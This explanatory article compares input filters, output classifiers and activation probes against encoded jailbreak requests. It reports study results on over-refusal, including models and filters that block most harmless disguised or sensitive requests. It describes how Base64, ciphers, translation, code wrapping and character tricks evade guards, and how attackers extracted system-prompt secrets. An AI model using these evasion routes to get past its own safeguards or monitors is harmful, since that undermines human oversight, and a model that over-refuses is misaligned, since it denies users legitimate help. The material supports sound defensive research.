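# Checking a model's answers instead of its prompts: how well output classifiers, input filters and activation probes withstand newly encoded requests

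## Where a language model can be checked, and what it means to encode a request

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, so when a user types a question, it writes an answer. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer their models to the public through chat services. A model that can explain a chemistry lesson may also contain information that would help someone build a weapon or break into a network, so these companies add safeguards, which are technical measures meant to stop dangerous output even when a user tries hard to get it. Some safeguards are separate programs that read the model's input or output and block whatever looks harmful. How well such a program works depends a good deal on which of the two it reads, because users can disguise a request in many ways, and a disguise that hides the request may leave the answer undisguised.

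### The path of a request

Suppose someone types "How do I bake a cake?" into a chat window. The service splits this text (the prompt) into tokens, the units in which the model handles text. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters, or three quarters of a word, per token of English. Short common words tend to get a token each, so this question probably becomes seven tokens, one for each of the six words and one for the question mark. Text in other languages is split differently, and even a capital letter or a leading space can change the tokens.

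The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's list, drawing on the tokens before it. These numbers are the model's activations, with one list per token per layer. Nobody designed them for people to read, but they carry the information the model has computed about the text so far. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Some models first produce reasoning tokens that the user never sees.

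The service can hold the answer back until it is complete, or stream it, sending each piece as the model produces it. Streaming spares the user a wait but makes checking harder. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Streaming API responses*, warns that a partial answer may be more difficult to judge than a whole one. The service also can't take back text the user has already read.

### Three places for a check

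An input filter checks the user's request before the model starts to answer. Blocking a request at this stage saves the computation of answering it, but the filter has to predict what the answer would have been. An output classifier checks only the answer, which puts it at a disadvantage when the answer can't be understood without the request. For that reason, some developers use an exchange classifier, which checks the request and the answer together.

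The third place to check is inside the model. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input, rather than the text itself, while the model processes and generates text. Building one requires access to the model's internals, and a probe built for one model will not normally work on another.

OpenAI's moderation service for developers can check at the two outer positions, the request and the answer. A developer can ask for moderation results along with an answer, and gets a separate set for each position. Each set contains scores between 0 and 1 for categories such as violence or self-harm, plus a yes-or-no flag. The model answers regardless of the results, and the developer decides what to do. OpenAI advises against using the scores to block automatically, and notes that a proper refusal can be flagged if it discusses the harmful subject. With streaming,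 the scores arrive only after the model has finished. Safeguards against help with weapons are usually stricter. They block automatically, and some can cut an answer off midway.

All of this applies only when the company runs the model on its own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) notes that the user can then disable the additional monitors.

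### Refusal training and jailbreaks

The model itself may refuse a request before any separate check runs. Developers first train a model on a very large amount of text (pretraining), then train it to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is any technique that gets past this refusal training or the other safeguards.

Safety researchers worry most about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most questions in a domain such as chemical weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* that a dangerous technical project has many steps, and a novice, who cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, needs detailed and reliable help with nearly all of them. A trick that works on only one question does not provide that. For the cut-off, Sharma and colleagues speak of "the vast majority" of queries in a domain, while *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*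 (2026), from FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests safeguards, requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests.

Refusal training alone has a mixed record. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement of its classifier system, describes a test with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of them with its training alone, and over 95% were blocked when classifiers also checked the request and the answer. The prompts included many of the most effective attacks then known, so the 14% indicates how the model fared against people who knew those methods, rather than how it treated ordinary bad requests.

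Refusals have since improved a great deal. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It attributes the improvement to new training techniques. The model still fails to refuse about one request in twelve, and an attacker who fails can try again, so OpenAI keeps classifiers around the model and also looks for abuse after the fact.

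Outside testers have kept finding jailbreaks, but the time and money needed vary widely. By late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but the expert time needed rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart. In July 2026 FAR.AI ran one automated attack toolkit against four leading models. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost over $14,000. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain tested. FAR.AI calls its figures optimistic, since a skilled attacker would do better than the toolkit. The comparison also tested each model with all its safeguards at once, so we cannot tell how much of the difference comes from refusal training and how much from the checks around the model.

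### What an encoding is

Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does. *Jailbroken* (2023) argues that this can leave gaps in refusal training, because a model may learn abilities that its refusals do not cover, such as reading encoded text.

An encoding, in the sense that matters here, is any rewriting of a request that keeps its meaning but changes its surface. Here is the cake question three times:

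- In English: How do I bake a cake?
- In French: Comment faire un gâteau ?
- In Base64: `SG93IGRvIEkgYmFrZSBhIGNha2U/`

Base64 is a standard way of writing computer data with 64 printable characters, and it is common in e-mail attachments and web pages. *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) sets out the current standard. A computer stores the three letters of "How" as 24 binary digits. Base64 splits these into four groups of six, reads each group as a number between 0 and 63 (here 18, 6, 61 and 55), and looks the numbers up in a fixed table, which gives S, G, 9 and 3. It encodes the rest of the sentence the same way. Base64 uses no key, so anyone can decode it. But the encoded text contains none of the original words, so a program that searches it for "cake" will not find a match.

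Ciphers that swap letters, program code that assembles a question from fragments, and pictures of written words are also encodings. An encoding is not suspicious in itself. People write in French because they speak French, and programmers paste in Base64 because their files contain it, so a service that refused all unusual input would turn away many honest customers.

An encoding helps an attacker only if the guarded model, the one the checks protect, can read it. Stronger models can read more encodings, and a cheaper model used as a guard may not be able to read as many. The UK AI Security Institute gives this as a reason why a more capable system can be easier to attack if its defences have not improved too. Encodings are also common in practice. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers attacking deployed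 safeguards, and 19 of the 28 used ciphers to disguise both the requests and the answers.

### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A classifier gives each text a score, which should be high for harmful text and low for harmless text. Someone must choose a threshold, and the system flags any text that scores above it.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) formally describe the usual way to set a classifier's threshold. Each text x gets a score s(x), and the system flags the text when s(x) > τ. The builders choose the share α of innocent requests they are willing to flag, score a set of innocent requests, and set τ so that a share α of them scores above it. With 1,000 innocent requests and α at 1%, ten requests score above τ. Raising τ produces fewer false alarms but more missed attacks, and lowering it does the reverse. Only a classifier whose scores perfectly separated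 innocent requests from attacks would avoid this tradeoff.

One per cent can be a large number of requests when a service handles a million a day. The table compares two thresholds for the same imaginary classifier on such a service, assuming that 200 of the daily requests are attacks.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks caught | 95% | 80% |
| Share of innocent requests flagged | 1% | 0.05% |
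| Attacks caught | 190 | 160 |
| Attacks missed | 10 | 40 |
| Innocent requests flagged | 9,998 | about 500 |
| Attacks among all flagged requests | about 2 in 100 | about 24 in 100 |

At the lower threshold, nearly ten thousand people a day are wrongly refused, and a reviewer going through the flagged requests would read about fifty innocent ones for every attack. This can happen even with a good classifier, because innocent requests outnumber attacks by 5,000 to one, so flagging just 1% of them produces many false alarms. The higher threshold removes 95% of the false alarms but lets 30 more attacks through. Which threshold is better depends on what an attack can do and how many wrongful refusals the company will accept.

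People who set off a filter often have a good reason for asking about something sensitive. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that words like "bomb" or "Nazi party" in a historical or medical discussion could trigger filters, even though the filters were large models, not keyword lists.

Developers therefore report a refusal rate, the share of ordinary traffic that the checks block. An early prototype that Sharma and colleagues built for maximum robustness would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, too much for a commercial product. Their later version raised the model's existing refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes a system that flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

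The matching figure for attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain a sufficiently detailed harmful answer. Researchers have to decide how much detail is sufficient. Sharma and colleagues compared each answer with what a model without safeguards would have written. In a contest for human attackers, they counted an answer as a success if it earned at least half of that model's score for detail. In an automated test, an answer could count if it covered a quarter of the topics and met some further conditions. Success rates from different studies may not measure the same thing, so it helps to check how answers were graded before comparing them.

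A threshold that keeps false alarms low in testing may not do so after launch. Tehabsim and colleagues tuned several detectors to a 5% false-alarm rate on a clean collection of written instructions, then tried them on messages from real chatbot users. One detector, which reads a model's internal states, flagged 23.6% of the harmless messages in one collection and 20.0% in another when it ran on Llama-2. Setting the threshold on real traffic brought false alarms back under control, but it also showed that the detectors mostly missed some kinds of attack, including some on which their overall accuracy score had looked high.

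So a classifier's builders rely on collected examples both to shape its score and to set its threshold. They can add French, Base64 and every cipher they have heard of to the collection, but an attacker can still make up a new one. Which check still works when its builders have never seen the encoding?

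## Filters on the request, and why new encodings get past them

The simplest input filter blocks any request that contains a word on a forbidden list. This takes almost no computing power, but it blocks harmless requests, such as a historian's question about a wartime bomb, and misses harmful ones that misspell the forbidden word. Developers have since built filters that assess the text as a whole, and most of these are language models. They handle new wording far better, but encodings still get past many of them.

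### How a filter reaches its verdict

One early step beyond word lists was to measure how odd a text looks. The survey *Attacks, Defenses and Evaluations for LLM Conversation Safety* (2024) groups this method with the rule-based filters. A small language model reads the request and gives each token a probability, based on the tokens before it. The perplexity of a request x with t tokens is then

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

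If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. Gibberish has a higher perplexity than ordinary prose, so a perplexity filter catches attacks that attach strings of nonsense to a request. But it doesn't measure harm, so a fluent harmful request passes. In *DecipherGuard* (2025), Yang, Fu and colleagues tested such a filter on 18,790 jailbreak prompts of ten kinds, and it stopped about 29% of them.

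Llama Guard is a typical modern filter. Meta built it by training an ordinary language model further on texts labeled safe or unsafe under a list of hazard categories. A program puts the user's request into a fixed template that explains the task, and the model answers "safe" or "unsafe". The service needs only the probabilities of those two words, which one pass through the network provides. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, works similarly. The versions discussed below are small models, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) for Llama Guard and 7 billion for WildGuard.

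Training adjusts such a filter until its outputs match the labels on its examples. It can handle a reworded request because it learned in pretraining which words have similar meanings. But a cipher turns the request into tokens that resemble nothing in the filter's harmful examples. Unless the filter can decode them, it can classify the request only by how the text looks.

### What encodings do to the verdict

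Yang and colleagues started from 1,879 unsafe prompts in plain English, of which Llama Guard blocked 82%. Across ten kinds of jailbreak, its block rate fell to 57%, and it fell most for the encodings. Llama Guard blocked 33% of the prompts in Zulu, 5% in a Caesar cipher (which moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet) and 3% in Base64.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, ran a wider test. They rewrote 100 harmful requests in 19 ways and counted how many each guard blocked. ("Guard" is the usual name for a filter of this type.)

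| Form of the request | Blocked by Llama Guard 3, of 100 | Blocked by WildGuard, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 98 | 99 |
| Twelve ciphers and character codes | 0 to 2 | 0 |
| Letters in reverse order | 0 | 0 |
| Words in reverse order | 65 | 73 |
| Five tricks with unusual characters | 0 to 92 | 0 to 75 |

The guards did well where the original words remained more or less visible. Llama Guard 3 blocked at least 79 requests on four of the five character tricks, which include swapping in look-alike letters from other alphabets and putting invisible characters between letters. But a result for one guard may not hold for another. When requests were written in extra-wide characters, Llama Guard 3 blocked 85 and WildGuard blocked none.

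A guard can pass an encoded request because it could not decode it, or because it decoded it and still classified it as safe. Further training on verdicts can fix only the second problem. To tell the two apart, Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the guard's activations for plain requests, then applied it to the encoded ones. With Llama Guard 3, the classifier flagged 77% of the requests in one Caesar cipher as harmful, while the guard blocked none of them. But the model from which Meta built the guard could not decode that cipher at all, so the classifier was probably responding to some surface feature, such as length. The harmful requests were longer on average than the harmless ones, and encoding kept that difference. After stricter controls, the only clear case of decoding without blocking was the invisible characters, where it affected 8 and 7 requests in 100. For the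 ciphers, the method could not show whether the guard had decoded the requests.

However, the underlying models' ability to read the encodings gives a strong hint. When asked only to write out the hidden text, the model behind Llama Guard 3 recovered nothing on 12 of the 19 encodings, and the one behind WildGuard recovered nothing on 14. A filter is usually smaller than the model it guards, because it has to run on every request and companies want to keep its cost down. Attackers can therefore use some encodings that the guarded model can read but the filter can't. Better training won't remove all of these encodings, because according to an impossibility result cited in *Unread or Unenforced?*, no filter much faster than its model can tell every harmful prompt from a harmless one.

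### Decoding the request first

The obvious remedy is to undo the encoding and give the filter plain text. DecipherGuard does this with three hand-built decoders in front of Llama Guard. It first tries to decode the request as Base64. If that fails, a language detector checks for Zulu, and Google Translate turns any Zulu into English. For everything else, the program tries each Caesar shift until the detector identifies the result as English. Decoding adds about 38 milliseconds to a check that takes 333, and the Caesar shifts account for nearly all of the added time.

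The complete system, which also includes some extra training for Llama Guard, blocked 99% of the Base64 requests, 85% of the Caesar ones and 76% of the Zulu ones. These are large gains, but the system had a decoder for every encoding in the test. Much of the improvement also came from the extra training. Over all ten kinds of jailbreak, the decoders alone raised the block rate from 58% to 76%, the training alone raised it to 92%, and the two together reached 94%. That training used 940 examples of the same ten attacks, all labelled unsafe, while the safe prompts in the test were ordinary instructions. The test therefore can't show whether the guard learned to recognise harm or learned to treat all encoded text as bad.

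*Reflex-Guard* (2026) shows more clearly how much one decoder contributes. The filter caught all 100 harmful Base64 requests with a decoding step and 7% without it. It caught none of the 60 requests that an attack had split into structured parts, a disguise it had no decoder for.

A hand-built decoder therefore helps only with encodings that its builder thought of. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, tried to remove this limit by using the guarded model as the decoder. They worked with vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. A guard checks the surface form of a request, so an encoded request can pass a guard that would block it in plain language. They named this problem the decode gap. To close it, the guarded model first transcribes any text in an image, then restates the whole request in one or two plain sentences, under an instruction not to answer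 it. If the restatement passes the guard, the model answers the original request. In principle, the model can restate any request that it understands well enough to answer.

They tested five guards on eleven encodings, five in text and six in images. The main block rates for harmful requests were:

| What the guard reads | Harmful requests blocked |
|---|---|
| The plain request | 97.4% |
| The same request wrapped in program code | 43.4% |
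| The code-wrapped request after decoding | 18 to 27% |
| A request hidden in an image, before transcription | 0% |
| The same request after transcription | 67 to 90% |

Four of the five guards read only text, so they could not see a request inside a picture, and transcription alone brought most of the gain. In a more detailed run, WildGuard blocked 9% of the image attacks at the start and 92% once it had the raw transcript. The paper does not explain why this run begins at 9% rather than zero. Asking the model to decode the transcript lowered the figure to 69%, because the restatement dropped much of the original wording. Transcription also led guards to block more harmless requests, though the increase varied widely. Llama Guard 3 blocked 70 percentage points more attacks and 9 points more harmless requests, while for WildGuard the increases were 84 and 69 points.

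Code is the hard case because decoding made the guards less likely to block harmful requests. Llama Guard 3 blocked 94% of the harmful requests in code as they stood, but only 21% after decoding. The guards could already see the code, so there was no hidden text to recover. Decoding reduced the code to a short prose summary, which can easily leave out what a program is for. According to the paper, these requests present the harmful content as something for the model to assemble, and the summary loses the signs that a guard would react to.

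To recover what decoding loses, Zhang and colleagues had the guard read the text from before decoding as well, and block if either version looked harmful. They then measured the result as an attacker would experience it, counting a request as lost if any of the eleven encodings got a harmful answer to it:

ASR = (1/|B|) · Σ maxₐ sₐ(b)

Here B is the set of harmful requests, and sₐ(b) is 1 if encoding a succeeds on request b and 0 otherwise. With no guard, the attacks succeeded on 89% of requests to one of the two models tested. The best guard alone lowered this to 66%, the best combination with decoding to 68%, and reading both versions to 43%. On the second model, the figures were 94%, 82%, 70% and 49%, in the same order. Averaging over the encodings would have made the attacker look about four times weaker, because different encodings succeed on different requests.

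The setting that reached 43% also caused the model to refuse 83% of harmless requests. These came from a benchmark of innocent questions that resemble harmful ones, and the model refused 26% of them even without a guard, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. Still, none of the 30 configurations brought attack success to 40% or below while refusing fewer than 70% of these harmless requests. The trade-off remained with a decoder ten times larger. The design also more than doubles the number of calls to the guarded model. The models and guards were all fairly small, and a stronger model might write better restatements, but for now decoding requests first looks like a partial defence that produces many false alarms.

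In a related approach, the guarded model restates the request in its own answer. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, trained models to write down the intent behind a request before responding to it. On Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the success rate of one automated rewording attack from 88% to 19%, but they did not test ciphers.

### Training on more encodings

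Builders can also train the filter on encoded requests and hope that it generalizes to new encodings. This approach works rather well with natural languages. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) trained a filter of about half a billion parameters on 13 languages and tested it on 11 others with little available text, such as Hausa and Icelandic. They measured F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe texts that the filter flags. The filter scored 86.3 on English and between 82.6 and 86.3 on the 11 new languages. A smaller version trained only on Hindi did as well on Sindhi as one trained on Sindhi. The tests were machine translations, though, which may be tidier than what real speakers write.

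CREST achieves this because it starts from a model whose pretraining covered 100 languages and which already gives related languages similar internal representations. A newly invented cipher was not part of that pretraining, which suggests that CREST's success may not extend to it.

Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, translated harmful requests into 53 natural languages and 20 ciphers. They trained a classifier that reads a large model's activations on about half of these languages and ciphers. It averaged 86% accuracy on the natural languages and 73% on the ciphers. On languages and ciphers missing from its training, it scored 82%, against 85% over the whole collection. PolyGuard, an ordinary text filter that they trained on the same selection, scored 75% on the unseen ones, and DuoGuard, a smaller filter, scored only 37%. Some of the ciphers were Caesar shifts, which differ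 only in how far the letters move, so an "unseen" cipher may have closely resembled one used in training.

Results were worse for a less familiar encoding, in which harmful requests were rewritten as Python programs. The OMNIGUARD classifier started at about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, and fewer than five examples brought it close to 100%. This helps a developer who learns of a new encoding quickly, but the first people to use it will still get past the classifier.

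A filter trained on encodings may also learn to treat a script, such as Arabic or Chinese, as a warning sign if most of the training text in that script is harmful. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) calls this the "script-to-label shortcut", and its developers designed their multilingual data to remove it. Unusual languages also don't always help the attacker. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that 22 of 61 model configurations were easier to jailbreak in English than in languages with little training text, although the study measured the models' own refusals, not separate filters.

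### Blocking coded conversation altogether

A developer could instead train the filter to block any attempt to set up a code, whatever the message contains. This makes sense against newly invented ciphers because the guarded model has never seen them either, so the user has to provide an explanation or examples, which the filter can read. It is less effective against Base64 and other common encodings, which the model already knows from pretraining.

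Every encoded request in *Unread or Unenforced?* came with a plain English sentence naming the encoding, yet Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard let nearly all the ciphers through. A stricter filter would have flagged the requests for that sentence alone, but it would also have flagged a student's cryptography exercise or a programmer's question about what an encoded string in a log file contains.

In *Blind, Not Weak*, Llama Guard 3 was the only guard that kept blocking harmful requests in code at its usual rate, but its block rate on harmless requests rose from 10% to 61% when they were wrapped in the same code. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, found a similar pattern in four small models that had no separate filter. The models refused between 1% and 16% of harmless requests in plain English, and between 30% and 99% of the same requests in look-alike letters.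 The model at 99% also refused 99% of the harmful requests, so a test with only harmful requests would have ranked it as the safest of the four, even though it no longer distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

Zhang and colleagues checked eleven papers on disguised attacks and two standard benchmarks for wrongful refusals, and found that none of them covered harmless requests in disguise. A filter's false-alarm rate on plain text is therefore weak evidence of how it treats harmless encoded requests. Whether this matters to a company depends on the encoding. Hardly anyone has an honest reason to write in look-alike letters, so refusing all such requests would inconvenience few people. Refusing all requests written as program code would inconvenience many more, because helping programmers is one of the main uses of these models.

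### Using a larger filter

A stronger filter catches more encoded requests, as expected if filters miss them because they are worse than the guarded model at understanding them. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* tested an attack that encrypts a request and places it in a programming task. OpenAI's moderation service flagged at most 10% of these requests, and Llama Guard flagged between 34% and 56%, depending on the guarded model. OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose reasoning model prompted to judge each request, flagged 97% to 99%.

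But o3 was also more capable than any of the seven models it was guarding, whereas a filter is usually weaker than the model it guards. A company could copy this arrangement for its small models, but it has no stronger model to check its best one. In a timing test, o3 took 7.2 seconds per case, compared with 0.03 seconds for Llama Guard. It cost just under one cent per case, or about $9,600 a day at a million requests a day. It also flagged 14% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, compared with 6% for Llama Guard. Prices for a given level of ability have fallen quickly since then, so the money may matter less than the delay and the false alarms.

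### What a filter on the request does well

These weaknesses matter when a determined attacker is willing to experiment with encodings. Most people who ask for something harmful don't disguise the request, and a small guard model handles those requests well. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Llama Guard caught 96% of undisguised harmful requests. It checks each request in one quick pass, before the guarded model starts writing. Even a filter with gaps forces attackers towards encodings that may work less well for them. *Blind, Not Weak* tested its own defence with attacks that split a request, and the splits that evaded it also worked poorly against an unprotected model.

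A request can also contain evidence that the answer lacks. Suppose a man writes that he wants to follow his former partner home, and asks when the last train leaves her station. The answer is just a departure time, so a filter that checks only the answer would have no reason to flag it. The same may happen when an attacker builds up to a harmful request over several messages. In such attempts against GPT-4 Turbo, Llama Guard flagged 96% when checking the user's side and 14% when checking the model's side. Part of the difference arises because only 32% of the attempts obtained a harmful answer, so most outputs contained little for a filter to detect. The input filter still identified people who were trying to misuse the model, including those who had not yet succeeded.

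## Why a check on the answer depends less on how the request was written

If a model understands a request for a cake recipe in English, in Base64 and in a new cipher, it may write the same recipe each time. A classifier that reads only the answer then only has to classify that one recipe.

### The argument in steps

The case for checking the answer runs as follows:

1. People can phrase a request in an unlimited number of ways, so no set of training examples covers them all.
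2. Whoever makes the request wants an answer they can use.
3. If the answer arrives in plain language, it looks much the same however the request was encoded.
4. A classifier trained on harmful answers in plain language therefore reads familiar text, even when the encoding is new.

In symbols, let x be a plain request, e(x) the same request in some encoding, and M(x) the model's answer to x. An input filter computes its score from e(x), and an output classifier computes its score s from M(e(x)). If the model answers both versions alike, then

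s(M(e(x))) ≈ s(M(x))

and the choice of encoding no longer matters.

An attacker also has less control over the answer than over the request. They can adjust every character of the request until a filter lets it through, but they can influence the answer only through the model. Zhang, Zhang and Foerster (2024), in *PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?*, add that attack prompts are often strange and unstructured, whereas a model's output is by nature typical text. To fool an output classifier, an attacker has to get the model to write an answer that is still useful but scores as harmless.

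This argument assumes that the answer is readable. The requester's need for a usable answer does not guarantee that, because someone who gets an answer in Base64 can decode it in seconds with a free program. Cunningham and colleagues note that coded language and substitutions can get past a classifier that reads only the output. To help keep answers readable, Sharma and colleagues trained their system's input classifier to block requests that set up a code, or that would make the answer unintelligible to anyone who had not read the request.

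### How output classifiers did on unfamiliar attacks

Sharma and colleagues also provided the most direct evidence for this argument. They collected jailbreak attempts that disguised ten questions about chemical weapons with ciphers, translation, rewording and known jailbreak tricks. From these they set aside 5,681 attempts that used methods missing from the classifiers' training data. Some were new jailbreaks, and others were designed to beat classifier-guarded systems.

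A classifier normally does worse on such a held-out set than on familiar attacks. The input classifiers did worse, although the gap narrowed as they got larger. The output classifiers did better on the held-out attacks, a result that Sharma and colleagues call counterintuitive and for which they offer two explanations.

One possible explanation is that the unfamiliar attack methods changed only the requests, and the answers looked like any others. This is the argument from readable answers again, and it can explain why the output classifiers did no worse, but not why they would do better.

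The other explanation does account for the improvement. In preliminary experiments, the held-out set contained more attacks that left the guarded model unable to write a reasonable-looking answer. Sharma and colleagues suspect these poor answers were easier to catch because they looked suspicious.

It matters a good deal which explanation did more of the work. An advantage that comes from readable answers should last, but one that comes from garbled answers will shrink as models get better at handling awkward requests. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much jailbreaks damage answers. They took mathematics and biology questions with known answers, made models refuse them, then jailbroke the models and marked the results. They defined the jailbreak tax as

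JTax = (BaseUtil − JailUtil) / BaseUtil

BaseUtil is the share of questions the original model gets right, and JailUtil is the share it gets right among those it answers under the jailbreak. If accuracy drops from 90% to 45%, the tax is 50%. Across eight kinds of attack, the tax ranged from very little to 92%.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* found that the tax falls as models improve. Across the paper's 28 jailbreaks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, while the much stronger Opus 4.6, with maximum reasoning time, lost 7.7%. This is partly because stronger models could decode ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Both studies graded answers for correctness and did not assess whether they looked suspicious, so the link to output classifiers is indirect. Still, a model that solves a problem correctly through a cipher will probably also write a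 tidy answer.

Input filters can benefit from a similar accident. *ExpGuard* (2026) found that some guards, including Llama Guard 3, flagged harmful specialist prompts more often after a jailbreak had disguised them. The paper suggests that these guards missed the harm in the technical wording and reacted to the disguise.

The held-out result is not a clean test of the argument, because Sharma and colleagues also varied the language and wording of the outputs in the training data, so the output classifiers were trained on more than plain English. A cleaner experiment would change only the encoding of the questions and count only the answers in plain language.

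### Filtering for a known secret

An output check is easiest to build when nobody has to judge whether an answer is harmful. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested such a case in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. Developers often give a model a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user does not see, and some put passwords in it. Deep and colleagues placed three secrets in a system prompt and built an automated attacker, itself a language model, to extract them. The attacker wrote ten attacks per round, kept the ones that came closest to succeeding, and rewrote them for the next round.

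The guarded model was Gemini 2.5 Pro with its own safety filters switched off. The table gives the round in which each defence first reached a leak score of 0.9 out of 1, the score for an answer containing all three secrets.

| Defence | Round of the first severe leak |
|---|---|
| Filter on the request (a pattern list and a language model) | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Tags that mark the user's text as data | 84 |
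| Instructions that rank the system prompt above the user | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Filter on the answer | none in 500 rounds |
| All of these together | none in 500 rounds |

The filter on the request failed first, even though it included a language model that screened for attacks. The filter on the answer blocked any response that contained pieces of the system prompt, and nothing leaked through it in 15,000 attacks. Deep and colleagues explain that this filter has to look for only a few strings, even though an attacker can ask for a password in endless ways. It also treats the same text the same way every time, however the request was worded.

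The zero is weak evidence, because the program that counted leaks searched for exact text, just as the filter did, so a response that passed the filter could hardly have counted as a leak. If the model had spelled out a password letter by letter or written it in Base64, both programs would have missed it, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. Most of them work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing for AI systems. The answer filter also may not have been the only thing that could protect the secrets. When the researchers removed it and kept all the other defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none scored above 0.10. A single secret scores 0.30, so no secret came out word for word.

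Human attackers have beaten similar filters. In a 2024 competition at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, teams tried to extract six-character secrets from models that other teams had defended. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) reports that teams who adapted their attacks to a defence often got the secret, even when the defence had seemed robust. Some also used a defence to confirm a guess, because the model's reply could change when it contained the true secret. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes cases in which a model returned the secret as a list of number codes or as separate letters, so a search for the exact string would have missed it. It recommends undoing such formatting before the filter runs, but this has the same limits as decoding requests.

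Harmful advice is much harder to filter than a password. A developer knows the password in advance, and because it is a random string, it is very unlikely to appear in an innocent answer. No one can list every harmful answer, because the same dangerous instructions can be worded in thousands of ways. A chemistry textbook may also share most of their vocabulary. A filter for harm therefore has to be a trained classifier with a threshold, which will miss some harmful answers and block some harmless ones. The password result shows that an output check can be unaffected by the wording of the request, but it is little evidence of how well a classifier will recognise dangerous advice.

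### A filter is only as good as its definition of a bad answer

Every defence needs a definition of a bad answer and a way to enforce it. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) separated the two in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*. They defined a bad answer as one that contains the word "purple", which nobody could dispute, and tested whether common defences could enforce that definition.

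The researchers trained three small models to avoid the word "purple", and on ordinary questions the best versions avoided it every time. When the researchers added nonsense strings that a computer had optimised against each model, the models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time. Further training on such strings worked until the researchers computed new ones, after which the models avoided the word between 0% and 8.7% of the time. The researchers also tried three defences that work on the request, such as paraphrasing it or measuring its perplexity. Against attacks adapted to them, these succeeded between 0% and 37.5% of the time. The attackers had full access to the models' internals, which users of a commercial chat service do not have. Still, an output filter that searches the answer for "purple" enforces this rule perfectly.

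The definition is therefore the weak point, and Kim and colleagues showed how easily a test can hide this. One benchmark grades answers with Perspective API, a tool that scores text for toxicity. When they used the same tool as an output filter, the measured toxicity of five models fell from between 32% and 92% to zero, because the filter and the benchmark used the same test for toxicity. The password experiment has the same flaw, since its filter and scoring program looked for nearly the same thing.

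A different definition did badly on harmless text, even though the filter enforced it faithfully. Kim and colleagues used a classifier from another safety benchmark to filter a model's answers to ordinary reading-comprehension questions. It rejected 64.3% of them, and the model's score fell from 51.7% to 16.8%.

Zhang, Zhang and Foerster took their definition from the guarded model itself. Their method, PARDEN, asks the model to repeat the answer it has just written. A model with refusal training usually copies harmless text almost word for word but declines to copy harmful text. PARDEN compares the answer y with the repetition using BLEU, a measure of word overlap from machine translation that runs from 0 to 1, and flags the answer when

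BLEU(y, REPEAT(y)) < t

for a chosen threshold t. The average was about 0.95 for harmless answers and 0.44 for harmful ones. With Llama-2-7B, a threshold that caught 90% of harmful answers also flagged 2.0% of harmless ones. Asking the same model directly whether the text was harmful produced 24.8% false alarms at the same catch rate.

PARDEN failed on Mistral-7B, which had no safety training and therefore no suitable definition of harm for the method to use. The model repeated harmful and harmless text alike. To catch 90% of Mistral-7B's harmful answers to dangerous instructions, PARDEN would have had to flag every harmless answer too.

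Filters in everyday use also have gaps in their definitions. Yeo and colleagues applied OpenAI's moderation service to both the requests and the answers of Llama-3.1-8B. In a separate test, they used Llama Guard 3, which read each request and answer together. They attacked both setups with PAIR, the automated method from their test of intent-aware training. PAIR uses a language model to try up to 45 rewordings of a harmful request. It succeeded on 88% of requests without a filter and still succeeded on more than half with either filter. OpenAI's filter also led to many more refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

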